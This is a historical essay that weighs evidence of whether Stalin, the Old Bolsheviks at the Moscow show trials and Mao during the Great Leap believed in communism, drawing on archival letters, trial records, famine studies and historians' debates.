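Stalin took long holidays in the south of the Soviet Union and ran the country from there by letter and telegram. By the end of 1930 he had no remaining rival in the Politburo, so he had less reason than anyone else in the country to say things he did not believe. His messages to the men he left in Moscow are some of the best evidence historians have about his convictions.

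### The papers

Vyacheslav Molotov, who became head of the government in 1930, kept letters that Stalin sent him between 1925 and 1936 and gave them to the party archive in the 1960s. Yale University Press published them in 1995. The historian Harold Shukman pointed out in *Russia's poisonous penpals* (Times Higher Education, 1996) that Molotov had years to sort through the letters before handing them over. The collection has few letters from 1931 to 1936 and none from 1934.

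Lazar Kaganovich, Stalin's deputy in the party, exchanged letters and telegrams with him throughout those years, and the Russian edition of their correspondence runs to 798 pages. In one message, *Stalin to Kaganovich and Molotov* (1936), sent from the resort of Sochi at 4:05 in the morning, Stalin complained about *Pravda*'s coverage of a trial. Historians can also read secret party circulars, the surviving Politburo transcripts and the notes Stalin made in his books.

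Stalin's own archive also needs to be read with care. Fitzpatrick, in *Just like that* (2018), a review of Kotkin's biography, called it "so beautifully crafted as to be a work of art". Molotov, a loyal communist into old age, would have had good reason to destroy a letter in which Stalin laughed at communism, so the lack of such letters in his collection is weaker evidence of Stalin's sincerity than it seems.

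### The same language in secret

Kotkin thinks the most important fact about the formerly secret documents is that the leaders "used the same language" in them as in public. In a conversation with the journalist Bill Keller, published by the Open Society Foundations as *Stalin/Putin*, he said the leaders analysed events in the same categories whether or not outsiders could hear. He added that historians cannot always take secret documents at face value, but he had no doubt that the leaders were communists.

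Sarah Davies and James Harris, who edited a volume of archival studies, point out in *Joseph Stalin* that he used Marxist language even in his most intimate letters. They also quote a colleague's remark that the Soviet Union did not keep two sets of books on ideological questions. Many earlier writers had seen Stalin as a politician who wanted power for its own sake and quoted Marx to justify it, and E. H. Carr thought Russian nationalism was the only political creed that moved him deeply. If they were right, we would expect Stalin to have dropped the Marxist language among friends.

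In August 1934, while on holiday, Stalin wrote to Kaganovich to complain about how the editors of a party journal had presented a letter by Friedrich Engels. He suspected that Zinoviev was behind it. The complaint suggests that Stalin took Marxism seriously and didn't see it merely as a story for the masses, although the quarrel also gave him something to use against Zinoviev, an old opponent.

The notes in Stalin's books are better evidence of his beliefs, because he had no colleague to impress when he wrote in a margin. Erik van Ree studied Stalin's library and reported in *Stalin and Marxism* (1997) that his notes on Marx, Engels and Lenin suggest general agreement with them until the end of his life. Stalin identified with some of the tsars as strong rulers but took no interest in traditional Russian thought. He kept reading and annotating Marxist books after the purges, when nobody dared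 to argue with him about Marx. His earlier study is weaker evidence of belief, because even a cynic would have studied Marx to out-argue Trotsky.

Stalin's early mistakes also make him look like a believer, because a careerist would have found it easier to copy Lenin correctly. Lenin taught that workers would never arrive at socialism unless the party brought it to them, while Plekhanov thought they would get there anyway, only more slowly. In two letters of 1904 Stalin defended Lenin and called Plekhanov "completely mad", yet he repeated Plekhanov's explanation almost word for word. The next year he compared workers without a party to a ship that would still reach the shore without a compass. In *Stalin as a Marxist Philosopher*, Van Ree (2000) finds Plekhanov's influence in Stalin's philosophy decades later.

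Stalin's private papers make it likely that he understood the world in Marxist terms, but they are weaker evidence that he still cared about equality. The letters deal largely with grain, appointments and enemies, and he could have seen class enemies everywhere without expecting a classless society to follow their defeat.

### Secret talk was not free talk

The Politburo's condemnation of A. P. Smirnov in November 1932 shows why communists might have kept to approved language even in private. N. B. Eismont, the head of trade in the Russian republic, had complained about the party's policies to an acquaintance named Nikolskii. Nikolskii told another party member, Savelev, who wrote to the Central Committee. The police then questioned Eismont and V. N. Tolmachev, a former interior minister of the Russian republic, and both men's statements implicated Smirnov.

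Smirnov denied that he had made any criticism and said he had not discussed politics with Tolmachev, whom he had known since childhood. Stalin objected that the group had used words like "remove, replace". The party expelled Eismont and Tolmachev and handed their cases to the secret police.

Stalin had a transcript made so that other party members would learn from the case. In the 1920s too, according to the Hoover Institution, speakers usually edited their remarks before the party sent the transcripts to the Central Committee. Leaders at these meetings often expected hundreds of ambitious colleagues to read their words, though not the public. The "same language" argument is therefore weak evidence about what most of them believed.

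The private papers are stronger evidence about Stalin himself, since after 1930 nobody could punish him for a joke about Marx. He still had some reason to be careful, because his authority rested on his claim to be Lenin's best pupil and he could not be sure who would read a letter. In August 1929, for example, he asked Molotov to show one to Anastas Mikoyan, the trade minister. In it he called for trials of people who deceived the state over grain. He also praised the new "continuous week", under which factories ran every day and workers took their days off in turn, as one of the party's greatest achievements in production. He had already decided on the scheme and did not need to persuade Molotov, so his enthusiasm was probably real.

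### Why Stalin collectivized

Kotkin argues that collectivization makes no sense without Marxist conviction. The main drive began in the winter of 1929–1930. The police arrested those they considered the most dangerous kulaks and shot many of them. They deported a second group to remote regions and moved a third within their home regions. The economist Michael Ellman estimates that about three million peasants suffered one of these fates between 1930 and 1933. He writes in *The Role of Leadership Perceptions and of Intent in the Soviet Famine* (2005) that most of those arrested in the first group were not kulaks by the police's own classification. The country also lost more than half its livestock.

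Kotkin argues that collectivization made no net contribution to industry, which counts against the older explanation that a poor country had to collectivize to industrialize. The timing counts against a second explanation, that Stalin used collectivization to defeat Bukharin, because Bukharin had lost his Politburo seat by the time the main drive began. Kotkin also points out that the policy endangered Stalin's own dictatorship, and that the leaders talked constantly about kulaks in private.

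The need for grain partly explains collectivization. In August 1930 Stalin told Molotov to press grain exports "with all your might", because foreign credits would follow. A ruler with no interest in Marx could have written the same thing, and might also have imposed heavy taxes and requisitions on the peasants, as the tsar's ministers had. But such a ruler would have had much less reason to abolish private farming, which Marxists expected to produce new capitalists.

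R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft found that from 1929 Soviet leaders expected tractors to replace horses within a few years and most peasants to support the collective farms. As late as the summer of 1931, Stalin expected a record harvest. These mistaken expectations are good evidence that he believed in collectivization, but they also mean that he did not knowingly risk his power for the doctrine in 1929. He came closer to doing so in 1932, when he kept the collective farms despite seeing the damage.

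Stalin was less honest about his own part in collectivization. In March 1930, when the campaign was going badly, he published an article called "Dizzy with Success", which blamed local officials for the excesses. *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33* (Davies and Wheatcroft, 2006) describes the article as a way to cover up his responsibility.

### Confessions to order, 1930

In the autumn of 1930 the secret police were holding dozens of economists and engineers. The police accused two of the economists, Nikolai Kondratiev and Alexander Chayanov, of leading a "Toiling Peasant Party", and one of the engineers, Leonid Ramzin, of leading an "Industrial Party". They had invented both parties. Ramzin confessed that Russian capitalists in exile had planned a foreign invasion for 1930 and then postponed it.

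Stalin read Ramzin's confession and called the story "very probable and important" in a letter to Vyacheslav Menzhinsky, the head of the secret police (*Letter to V.R. Menzhinsky*, 1930). He wanted the prisoners' future testimony to concentrate on the invasion and why its organizers had put it off, and he suggested that perhaps Poland or Romania had not been ready. He told the police to show Ramzin's testimony to another prisoner, Larichev, and then question Larichev on the same points. He also told them to put Kondratiev and Chayanov "through the wringer".

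Stalin told Menzhinsky that he wanted the testimony because, if the other prisoners confirmed it, communists abroad could use it in a campaign that would hold off an invasion for a year or two. An investigator who wanted to know whether the story was true would have kept the witnesses apart, but Stalin did the opposite. On 25 October the Politburo decided to make the invasion the central issue of the trial.

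Stalin's letter to Menzhinsky fits best with a real fear of invasion and very little interest in whether these particular prisoners were guilty. He reasoned at length about which exiles had the money and foreign connections to organize an attack. He could have been hinting at what Menzhinsky should produce, but a hint could have been shorter. Once the police had forced the prisoners to agree with one another, their statements seemed to confirm his fear.

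Davies and Harris write that Stalin never felt secure. They describe research on the later show trials that finds he was lashing out at "chimerical enemies" largely of his own making. They also think he clearly saw how useful such enemies were for mobilizing the population. He also used this method at home. In September 1930, when food was short in the cities, the Politburo ordered newspapers to publish the confessions of alleged "wreckers" in the meat, fish and vegetable trades, according to a note on one of Stalin's letters to Molotov. The police then shot the accused.

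According to the publisher's summary of *Stalin's letters to Molotov, 1925-1936*, Lars Lih, who edited the letters in English, found in them a blend of "cynicism and belief, manipulation and sincerity". The letter to Menzhinsky fits that description well, because it shows that Stalin could sincerely believe in the danger while treating the evidence cynically in the same paragraph.

### The famine of 1932–1933

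Drought ruined much of the 1931 harvest, and the 1932 harvest was even worse. The government had been taking grain for the towns and for export, and the farms had lost many of their horses. Davies and Wheatcroft estimate that about 5.7 million people died in the famine that followed, and Kotkin gives a range of five to seven million. In his second volume, Kotkin puts the deaths at 3.5 million of Ukraine's 33 million people, or about one in nine, and at up to 1.4 million of the 6.5 million in Kazakhstan, or up to about one in five. In Kazakhstan the state was also forcing nomads to settle.

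Stalin knew by June 1932 that people were hungry. That month the Ukrainian government asked him and Molotov for food and a lower quota. According to *Depicting Genocide*, a site on responses to the famine, he apparently never replied, but he told Kaganovich that he was unwilling to grant either request. On 18 June Stalin wrote to Kaganovich and Molotov that parts of Ukraine with good harvests were already in ruin and famine. He blamed officials who had divided the quota mechanically among the villages, and wanted to make the regional party secretaries personally responsible.

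Stalin kept claiming that the 1932 harvest was better than the previous one. This mistake had terrible consequences. Suppose officials in Moscow believe that a village has harvested 1,000 tonnes of grain when it has harvested only 700. The villagers need 600 tonnes to live on and the state wants 300. The officials think the village has 100 tonnes to spare, but it is 200 tonnes short. When it fails to deliver, they conclude that the peasants are hiding grain.

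In August 1932 Stalin pushed through a decree that punished the theft of grain with death. "We may lose Ukraine", he wrote to Kaganovich on 11 August. *The Holodomor A Prologue to Repressions and Terror in Soviet Ukraine* describes his distrust of the republic's leaders and his unhappiness with its police chief, Stanislav Redens. Six days later the government cut the Ukrainian quota by 0.6 million tonnes. Together with further cuts in October and January, this lowered the quota from 5.83 million tonnes to 3.77 million, but the cuts came too late and officials still used force to collect the rest. In December the Ukrainian leadership blacklisted six villages, stopping all trade in them and removing the goods from their shops.

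That month Stalin sent party officials across the country the records of a police investigation in Orekhov, a Ukrainian district. A farm chairman had testified that the district secretary, Golovin, told him to accept the quota on paper and deliver only part of it. According to the testimony, which appears in *Famine in Ukraine*, Golovin said the district's leaders knew perfectly well that the quota was unrealistic. In his covering note, Stalin took this as proof of treason rather than a warning that his figures were wrong. He quoted Lenin on swindlers and demanded five to ten years in prison for the officials. If he believed they were traitors, he was disregarding evidence that the quota was unrealistic.

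In April 1933 the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to Stalin from the Don region. He reported that officials there had thrown 1,090 families out of their homes in the frost and forbidden the neighbours to take them in. A baby had frozen to death in its mother's arms. To find hidden grain, officials had set fire to people's clothes, made them sit on hot stoves and staged mock executions. Sholokhov insisted that these were not isolated excesses.

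Stalin replied on 6 May that the government had already provided the help Sholokhov had asked for, and that an investigator would follow. In *From the correspondence between M.A.Sholokhov and I.V. Stalin*, he concedes that officials trying to curb the enemy sometimes hit friends by accident and "sink to sadism". But he said Sholokhov saw only one side. Stalin wrote, in Ellman's translation, that the "esteemed grain growers" had gone on strike and "would not have minded leaving the workers and the Red Army without bread". He called this a quiet war against Soviet power.

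Stalin had some grounds for saying that peasants were resisting. The historian D'Ann Penner calls what happened an "agrarian strike" (Penner (1998)). But people who hide grain because they expect to starve are not waging war on the state. Stalin had little to gain by persuading one novelist in a private letter that they were, so he may well have believed it. The belief was also very convenient, because it made the victims responsible.

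Soviet leaders used the same Marxist terms in secret and in public, but they could still lie about facts, as they did about the famine. Between February and July 1933 the Politburo secretly approved small amounts of food aid in at least 35 decisions, and said nothing in public. When a Ukrainian party official asked for help, Stalin accused him of having "made up a fable about famine". After American journalists reported on the Kuban, a grain region in the North Caucasus, he wanted foreign correspondents barred from travelling (*Stalin's note to L.M. Kaganovich and V.M. Molotov*, February 1933).

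### Did Stalin mean to starve the peasants?

In *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986), Robert Conquest argued that Stalin organized the famine as genocide against the Ukrainians. Getty reviewed this thesis sceptically for the London Review of Books. In *Red Famine* (2017), the journalist Anne Applebaum emphasized the measures of late 1932, which she thinks Stalin used to make a general famine much deadlier in Ukraine.

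Davies and Wheatcroft found no evidence that Stalin set out to starve anyone. In March 1933 the Ukrainian party leader, Stanislav Kosior, wrote to Stalin that the peasants were to blame, but urgently asked for grain to feed them. He would hardly have written this if he knew Stalin was starving them on purpose. The secret police also criticized local officials for taking peasants' last food. Davies and Wheatcroft ask who could have carried out a starvation policy that neither the party leaders nor the police knew about. They report that Conquest told them in 2003 he did not think Stalin had purposely inflicted the famine. Conquest by then believed Stalin could have prevented it but put other Soviet interests first, "thus consciously abetting it".

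Ellman thinks Davies and Wheatcroft go too far in ruling out deliberate starvation. He argues that Stalin would not have put an order to starve peasants on paper, and that starvation took fewer state resources than deportation, which needed trains and guards. He also suggests that when Stalin accused the peasants of waging war by starvation, he was accusing them of what he was doing himself, as Ellman thinks he did in several other statements. This last argument is ingenious but weak. The Russian phrase translated as "war by starvation" can also mean a war of attrition, and as Davies and Wheatcroft reply, Stalin blamed scapegoats whether or not he had intended the outcome. Ellman acknowledges that the intended deaths may have been a very small part of the total.

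Suny calls the famine the result of "incompetence and brutality". He argues that the state wanted Ukrainians to produce grain but took so much that it left them without seed. Kotkin also concludes that it was unintentional, and that "the famine was Soviet" rather than Ukrainian. The cuts in quotas and exports support their view. Grain exports fell from 4.8 million tonnes in 1931–1932 to 1.8 million the next year, instead of the 6.2 million originally planned. Even so, the state exported this grain while millions starved. Stalin probably did not plan the famine, but once it had begun he let people die because he put other things first.

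As with the terror, settling whether he intended the deaths would not settle whether he believed in communism.

### Stalin and the cause

Suny offers one explanation for the mixture in the papers. He told Meduza that even before 1917 Stalin would do anything for the revolution and "identified himself with that cause", so he was always promoting both himself and the revolution. In power, Suny says, Stalin became a statist who cared above all about preserving the Soviet state and would use any means to do it. He took his understanding of history from Marx and Lenin but narrowed it and interpreted it in his own way.

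This fits his treatment of Smirnov. If Stalin thought socialism depended on him, he could sincerely regard drunken talk of replacing him as an attack on socialism. Kotkin suggests that the party's criticism of Stalin over collectivization came to haunt him, rather than the peasants' suffering. Fitzpatrick finds this plausible but impossible to prove.

The conflict between Stalin's loyalty to socialism and his concern for his own reputation was clearest over foreign aid. Lenin's government had openly admitted the famine of 1921–1922, and American food saved many lives. During the famine of 1933, Stalin did not try to get grain from abroad. The country was short of foreign currency, but Davies and Wheatcroft think he was also unwilling to undermine his claims that collectivization had succeeded. He may have told himself that he was protecting socialism, but more food would have helped the collective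 farms more than a good reputation, and the reputation at stake was largely his own.

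## Why Old Bolsheviks confessed and stayed loyal, 1936–1938

At three public trials in Moscow between August 1936 and March 1938, 54 people were accused of plotting against the Soviet state, and almost all of them confessed. Several had led the revolution alongside Lenin. They admitted to crimes they had not committed and praised Stalin, who then had most of them shot. Some prisoners also declared their love for the party in private letters. They may not have meant it, because the secret police were holding them, beating some of them and threatening their families. The letters therefore do not prove that the prisoners believed in communism to the end, although readers have often taken them as proof.

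### What the defendants admitted

| Trial | Best-known defendants | Main admissions | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1936 | Zinoviev, Kamenev | Organizing the murder of Sergei Kirov, the Leningrad party leader, and planning to kill Stalin | 16 death sentences |
| January 1937 | Pyatakov, Radek, Sokolnikov | Sabotaging industry and plotting with Trotsky, Germany and Japan | 13 death sentences, 4 prison terms |
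| March 1938 | Bukharin, Rykov, Krestinsky, Yagoda | Preparing a coup and planning to break up the Soviet Union | 18 death sentences, 3 prison terms |

Georgy Pyatakov had been deputy head of heavy industry, Karl Radek a leading journalist, Grigory Sokolnikov a finance minister, and Nikolai Krestinsky a diplomat. Genrikh Yagoda had run the secret police until September 1936 and had helped prepare the first trial.

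Each trial produced suspects for the next. In August 1936 defendants named Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky as accomplices. Tomsky killed himself when he read that the prosecutor was investigating them, according to an extract from Stephen Cohen's biography of Bukharin in *Bucharins sista strid* (Marxistarkiv). That December Yezhov, Yagoda's successor, told the Central Committee that Pyatakov, Radek and Sokolnikov had confirmed Zinoviev's testimony against them (*Attacks on Bukharin and Rykov*, Seventeen Moments in Soviet History). Pyatakov had earlier voted by telegram to expel Sokolnikov from the party. The prosecution had almost no evidence besides such statements, and by 1988 Soviet courts had cleared nearly all the defendants.

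### How the police obtained confessions

The best evidence of police methods comes from a secret case in which a special court condemned Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, Iona Yakir and six other army commanders to death in June 1937. An official Soviet inquiry in the early 1960s worked out how the police had built the case. Part of its findings appears in English as the *Shvernik Report on the trial against Tukhachevsky and other members* (2009).

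Vitaly Primakov, one of the eight, held out for nine months. Officers sat beside him and let him sleep only two or three hours a day, and former policemen said he was also severely beaten. Within two weeks of giving in, he had named 40 fellow officers. Another prisoner, Medvedev, kept telling his interrogators that his testimony was lies, and withdrew it at his trial. Boris Feldman cooperated once his interrogator made his life easier. He thanked the interrogator for biscuits, apples and cigarettes, and added that his statement would be easy to revise.

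Khrushchev's government wanted to blame Stalin, and some of the interrogators the inquiry quoted had testified while under arrest. But Feldman wrote his note during the purges, and former policemen who were not under arrest described similar methods in the 1950s and 1960s.

Prisoners also had families to protect. Two days before his trial, Yakir wrote to Stalin that he had confessed everything and would die with words of love for Stalin, the party and the country. Stalin wrote "scoundrel and prostitute" on the letter. Yakir also asked Kliment Voroshilov, the defence minister, to look after his family. The police exiled his wife and son, and that September they arrested the boy, who was fourteen.

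Many people misunderstood Yakir's letter because they first heard only part of it. In 1961 Alexander Shelepin, the head of the KGB, read the loyal passages to a party congress but left out the admission of guilt, so Yakir sounded like an innocent man insisting on his honesty. The fuller text, published in the 1990s, reads more like a plea for mercy. Yakir may have been sincere, but he would have had good reason to profess loyalty even if he felt none.

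Promises to spare defendants' lives also helped secure confessions. Cohen thought some Politburo members had agreed to the first trial only because Stalin promised not to execute Zinoviev and Kamenev. Stalin broke that promise, but the court spared Radek and Sokolnikov five months later, which gave the next defendants some reason to hope.

### A last service to the party

The best-known alternative explanation comes from *Darkness at Noon* (1940), a novel by the former communist Arthur Koestler. Its protagonist, Rubashov, is an old revolutionary who has always put the party above the truth. His interrogator persuades him that a false confession is the last service he can do for the party. Koestler did not think this explained every confession. Rubashov reflects that some prisoners gave in from fear, others hoped to save themselves or their families, and only the best did it for the party.

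The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty argued in *Humanism and Terror* (1947) that revolutionaries judge people by the results of their actions, regardless of intent. By that standard, if Bukharin's opposition to Stalin had weakened the country before a war, he could accept responsibility for treason while denying that he was ever a spy. This fits what Bukharin said in court well, but it does not explain why he refused to testify for three months after his arrest.

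A remark attributed to Pyatakov seems to support Koestler. In Paris in 1928, Nikolai Valentinov, a former Menshevik, accused him of lacking courage. Pyatakov reportedly replied that a true Bolshevik would believe black was white if the party required it, because there was no life for him outside the party. The party had expelled Pyatakov a few months before, and he had just renounced his opposition to get back in.

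Pyatakov had little to gain from Valentinov except his respect, but that gave him a reason to present his surrender as a heroic act of will. The only record of his remark is Valentinov's, published in 1958, long after the trials and Koestler's novel had made it seem prophetic. Even if Valentinov remembered it perfectly, Pyatakov was describing what he could make himself believe while he was free and expected a good job, so the remark is weak evidence about why he confessed in prison nine years later.

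### A ritual of apology

*The Road to Terror*, a collection of party documents with commentary by Getty and Naumov (1999), treats confession as a ritual. The party expected a member accused of error to "disarm", which meant agreeing with the accusation and apologizing. This confirmed that the party was right, and denying the charge was a further offence. According to Cohen, Bukharin told Molotov in early 1937 that he would not lie about himself. Molotov replied that refusing to confess would prove Bukharin was working for the fascists.

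The ritual of self-criticism had once had fairly mild consequences. After his defeat in 1929, Bukharin criticized himself and later became editor of the government newspaper *Izvestia*. So old party members had learned to apologize for things they did not regret and to expect something in return. This may explain how they knew what to say in 1936, but after the first executions they had much less reason to expect forgiveness.

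At the Central Committee in February 1937, Bukharin, who was on hunger strike, said he would not shoot himself because his suicide might hurt the party, and the members laughed. On the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's reading, Bukharin wanted them to recognize his inner sincerity, while they cared only about whether he submitted. By insisting on his private innocence, he was still putting himself above the party, which made him guilty in their eyes. This is a clever account of why they found him absurd, but the members, most of whom the police later shot as well, also had a simpler reason to laugh, which was that Stalin was watching.

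The historian Igal Halfin stresses guilt more than etiquette. Communists had to write autobiographies describing how they came to the truth and what doubts they had overcome, and their comrades then questioned them. In *Terror in My Soul* (2003), Halfin argues that this taught them to search their own souls for hidden treachery. Bukharin searched his in a letter to Stalin. He wrote that he was most troubled by a conversation in 1928, when he had assured Stalin he was incapable of intrigue although he was secretly meeting Kamenev. He called this his original sin and thought he was now suffering for it. Yet in the same letter he insisted that he was innocent of the crimes in his confession, so his guilt had not made him believe the charges.

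### What Bukharin told Stalin and what he hid from him

Bukharin wrote that letter in prison on 10 December 1937, three months before his trial. He marked it "very secret" and asked that nobody read it without Stalin's permission. It stayed in the archives until a Russian journal published it in 1993.

Bukharin promised Stalin that he would not withdraw his confession in public, but swore that it was false. He said he had had no "way out", because otherwise it would have seemed that he had not disarmed. His theory was that a general purge was under way before a war, to remove the guilty, those under suspicion and anybody who might come under suspicion, and he saw "something great and bold" in it. He wrote that he could be more at peace if Stalin was thinking this way. This is close to Koestler's idea, but Bukharin seems to have reached it after the police had already left him no choice, as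 a way of giving his confession some meaning.

Bukharin could also still hope to gain a great deal. In his letter, he asked for morphine instead of a bullet, and for a meeting with his wife, Anna Larina, whom the police had already arrested. He offered to campaign against Trotsky in America if Stalin spared him, with Larina held hostage for the first six months. Alternatively, he proposed 25 years in a labour camp, where he would found a university and several museums. Getty and Naumov read the letter as an attempt to save his life by showing that he understood the ritual and would play his part.

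Bukharin was tormented by the thought that Stalin might really believe he was guilty. He had known Stalin for more than twenty years but could not tell whether Stalin believed it.

Ten months earlier, shortly before his arrest in February 1937, he had written a very different message, a letter to a future generation of party leaders. He asked Larina to memorize it, and she remembered it through years of camps and exile. Cohen quoted it in 1973, and the Soviet press published it in the late 1980s.

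In the message he hid from Stalin, Bukharin described the secret police as a "devilish machine" run by well-paid officials without ideas, who fed Stalin's morbid suspicion. He asked the future leaders to read his letter to a party meeting and clear his name. He ended by telling them that the banner they carried to communism would have a drop of his blood on it.

What Bukharin wrote about Stalin and the purge depended on who would read it. He called the purge a crime in a letter to future party leaders, written before his arrest. He then wrote to Stalin from prison that he had learned to love him "wisely" and that the purge served world history. Prison may have changed his mind, but he was more probably flattering Stalin because Stalin could save him.

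In both messages he said that he was innocent, had loyally followed the party line for years, and was devoted to the communist cause. He never questioned one-party rule, and in the hidden letter he praised the early Cheka, whose cruelty he thought the revolution had justified. He expressed no regret in either message for what the party had done to people outside it, though millions of peasants had starved four years earlier.

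The hidden message is much better evidence of belief than the letter to Stalin, because Bukharin would have endangered himself and Larina if the police had found it. Still, he had reasons besides belief to write as a communist, since he wanted future communists to clear him and a pardon might one day help his wife and baby son. The wording also comes only from Larina, who spent decades trying to restore his reputation with the party. But a cynic who expected to die would probably not have cared so much what party leaders thought of him a generation later.

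### Bukharin in court

Cohen argued that Bukharin confessed to protect his family, not as a last service to the party like Rubashov in Koestler's *Darkness at Noon*. In Cohen's account, Bukharin then used the trial to fight back, accepting responsibility for everything in general while denying nearly every specific crime.

Bukharin's final speech, in Marxists Internet Archive's *Moscow Trials. The Case of Bukharin*, largely bears this out. He said he was guilty of treason and answerable for all the crimes of the "bloc of Rights and Trotskyites", the conspiracy he had supposedly led, but denied spying, ordering any murders or planning to kill Lenin in 1918. He pointed out that he had never met some of his fellow conspirators and that one had told the court he did not know what a Menshevik was. The trial rested on confessions, and he called confession "a medieval principle of jurisprudence".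 Time's *RUSSIA* noted that the secret programme he admitted to was much the same as the one he had published in 1929.

Bukharin told the court that he repented because he had asked himself in prison what he would be dying for if he died unrepentant, and had found "an absolutely black vacuity". He dismissed foreign talk of hypnosis, Tibetan drugs and the Slavic soul. Koestler's readers know this passage well, but Bukharin was speaking in front of the judges who would decide whether he lived. The official transcripts should also be read with caution, because Stalin and the presiding judge, Vasily Ulrikh, corrected them by hand. They probably did not invent the main points, since foreign journalists were in the room.

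Cohen published his biography of Bukharin twenty years before the letter to Stalin appeared, and the letter makes his portrait look too heroic. A man set on putting Stalin on trial would hardly have offered to defend the trials in America. But in court Bukharin contested far more than he would have if he had only wanted to please Stalin or serve the party. He seems to have wanted to live, to save his family, to keep some of his honour and to avoid harming the Soviet Union, and he could not do all of these at once.

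### Those who refused

On the first day of the 1938 trial, Krestinsky withdrew his confession. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Bukharin and his Trial* quotes him telling the judge that he had not committed "a single crime", and that he had been a party member before his arrest and still was one. The next day, after a night in police custody, he confessed again and blamed his denial on false shame.

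Far more people took back their confessions where the public could not hear them. In June 1939 Ulrikh wrote to Stalin about a large number of political cases before the military courts, including 1,700 in four districts. He reported that most of the defendants were withdrawing their testimony and citing the harsh conditions of the investigation. He advised keeping defence lawyers away from the files so they would not learn how the police had worked. Yezhov had fallen by then, so prisoners may have had more hope that a judge would listen. Even so, the letter makes the public trials look very unrepresentative. If 80 out of 100 prisoners would retract and the police tried only the other 20 in public, an observer would think that everybody confessed.

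Yezhov refused to confess at his secret trial in February 1940. His successor, Lavrenti Beria, had told him the day before that confessing would save his life. Yezhov told the court that the police had beaten him, and that he would not call himself a Polish spy because this would be a gift to the Polish landowners. He said the party had never needed lies. He asked the judges to tell Stalin that he would die with Stalin's name on his lips. He also asked them to spare his relatives, so he had a reason to sound loyal. But if he meant what he said about lies, he refused to confess out of the same loyalty that supposedly made Rubashov confess.

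### What loyalty under threat can prove

Loyalty that brought a prisoner no reward is better evidence of belief than praise for his captor. Krestinsky called himself a communist while defying the court, though he gained nothing obvious by it and could have denied the charges without saying it.

In the spring of 1936, before his arrest, Bukharin was in Paris on party business and Yezhov let his wife, Larina, join him there, yet they went home to Moscow. If Bukharin knew the danger, his return is strong evidence that he was attached to the country and the cause, but he may have underestimated it. When Yezhov took over the police that autumn, Bukharin was relieved and told Larina that Yezhov was an "honest person" who would not falsify things.

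Bukharin probably believed in communism until he died, and at least some of the others probably did too. It is much less clear that they were still thinking of a society of equals. They wrote about the party, and after thirty years in it they had few friends, memories or achievements outside it. Zalpeter, a senior policeman who interrogated such prisoners, thought they broke partly because only politics made their lives worth living.

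The Old Bolsheviks also had nobody else to turn to. Bukharin had defended closing the newspapers that might have printed support for him, and his party had banned all other parties. He had to address even the appeal he hid from Stalin to future leaders of the same party.

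## What Mao believed about the harvests and knew about the famine, 1958–1961

In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of Chinese agriculture, reported to Mao that the country had harvested about 425 million tonnes of grain that year. Tan knew that local officials exaggerated and had already allowed for this. He guaranteed at least 375 million tonnes. The real harvest was about 200 million tonnes.

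Over the next three years tens of millions of people died. Like Stalin in 1932, Mao was at first badly mistaken about how much grain the peasants had, and even his harshest critics partly accept this for 1958. By the summer of 1959 he had heard about both hunger and false figures. Historians disagree about whether, after that, his officials were still deceiving him, he had stopped wanting to know, or he knew and let people die.

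### The record harvests of 1958

In November 1957 Mao announced in Moscow that China would overtake Britain in fifteen years. Zhou Enlai, the premier, and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning with him, had thought Mao's plans were moving too fast, and early in 1958 they had to criticize themselves for it. The cautious party leader of Henan province lost his post, while Ke Qingshi, who backed Mao, rose to the Politburo. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, argue that such treatment taught officials which news Mao wanted to hear.

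On 8 June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat harvest of about 15 tonnes per hectare. Other places soon claimed more, and officials called each new record a "sputnik", after the Soviet satellite. By 5 September a claim from Guangdong had reached about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare, or 45 kilograms per square metre. The actual national average for grain that year was about 1.6 tonnes per hectare.

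All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures overstated their harvests to the central government. Jilin exaggerated least, by 13.4%. Sichuan exaggerated by 100% and Shandong by 307.8%, which means Shandong reported about four times what it had grown. The national statistics bureau could not correct these figures because it relied on local offices that answered to local leaders. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised the heads of the provincial offices to report whatever would please those leaders, but to keep the true figures in case the central government asked for them.

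Mao seems to have believed the reports of an enormous harvest. He and his colleagues worried about what to do with so much grain, and he proposed sowing less to rest the soil. The area under grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. This reduction is the best evidence that he believed the reports, because a ruler who cared only about steel and his own power would still have wanted as much grain as possible to feed his workers and sell abroad.

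According to Fan and colleagues, Mao knew that the harvest reports were somewhat exaggerated and thought some competition was good for morale. Tan's estimate shows how leaders could doubt the reports and still arrive at a figure twice the real harvest. They had no independent figure to start from, since the state had closed the private grain markets, where rising prices would have revealed a shortage.

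Mao had grown up on a farm, so his credulity about the harvests needs explaining. Fan and colleagues attribute it to wishful thinking. He had also just humiliated the colleagues most likely to correct him.

### Reports of hunger, 1958–1959

The central leadership had evidence of hunger even before the claims of record harvests began. On 25 April 1958, the Central Committee's General Office sent out a summary describing acute food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. In Anhui, 1.3 million people had no food supplies, and a report from Gansu counted 795 deaths since December. The summary appears in a collection of archival documents that the political scientist Thomas Bernstein (2013) reviews in *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*.

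In October 1958 Mao expressed concern that 40,000 people had starved to death in the south-western province of Yunnan. Bernstein's earlier article *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) describes how, late that autumn, Mao strongly condemned officials who worked peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest. He recognized that the officials did this largely because they feared being called rightists, the party's label for opponents of its policies. He demanded that they stop but would not give up the Leap.

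By March 1959 Mao was openly scornful of his officials' promises. At a party meeting in Shanghai, Bo Yibo reported on industry. The factories could finish only 16 to 20 of the 98 sets of steel-rolling machinery planned for the first quarter. *The Chairman's Interjections during Comrade Bo Yibo's Report on Industrial Production* (1959), a Chinese transcript from the Hebei provincial archive, records Mao saying that the ministers had beaten their chests and sounded like Marxists, and that a few days later half of it had turned out to be fantasy. When Bo mentioned a shortage of transport, Mao asked whether they were short by 1%, 10% or 90%. He suspected that officials used such vague complaints to hide what they had.

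Mao therefore suspected his officials both of promising too much and of holding grain back. If a county failed to deliver its grain, the first suspicion would have led him to lower the quota, and the second to send people to search for the missing grain.

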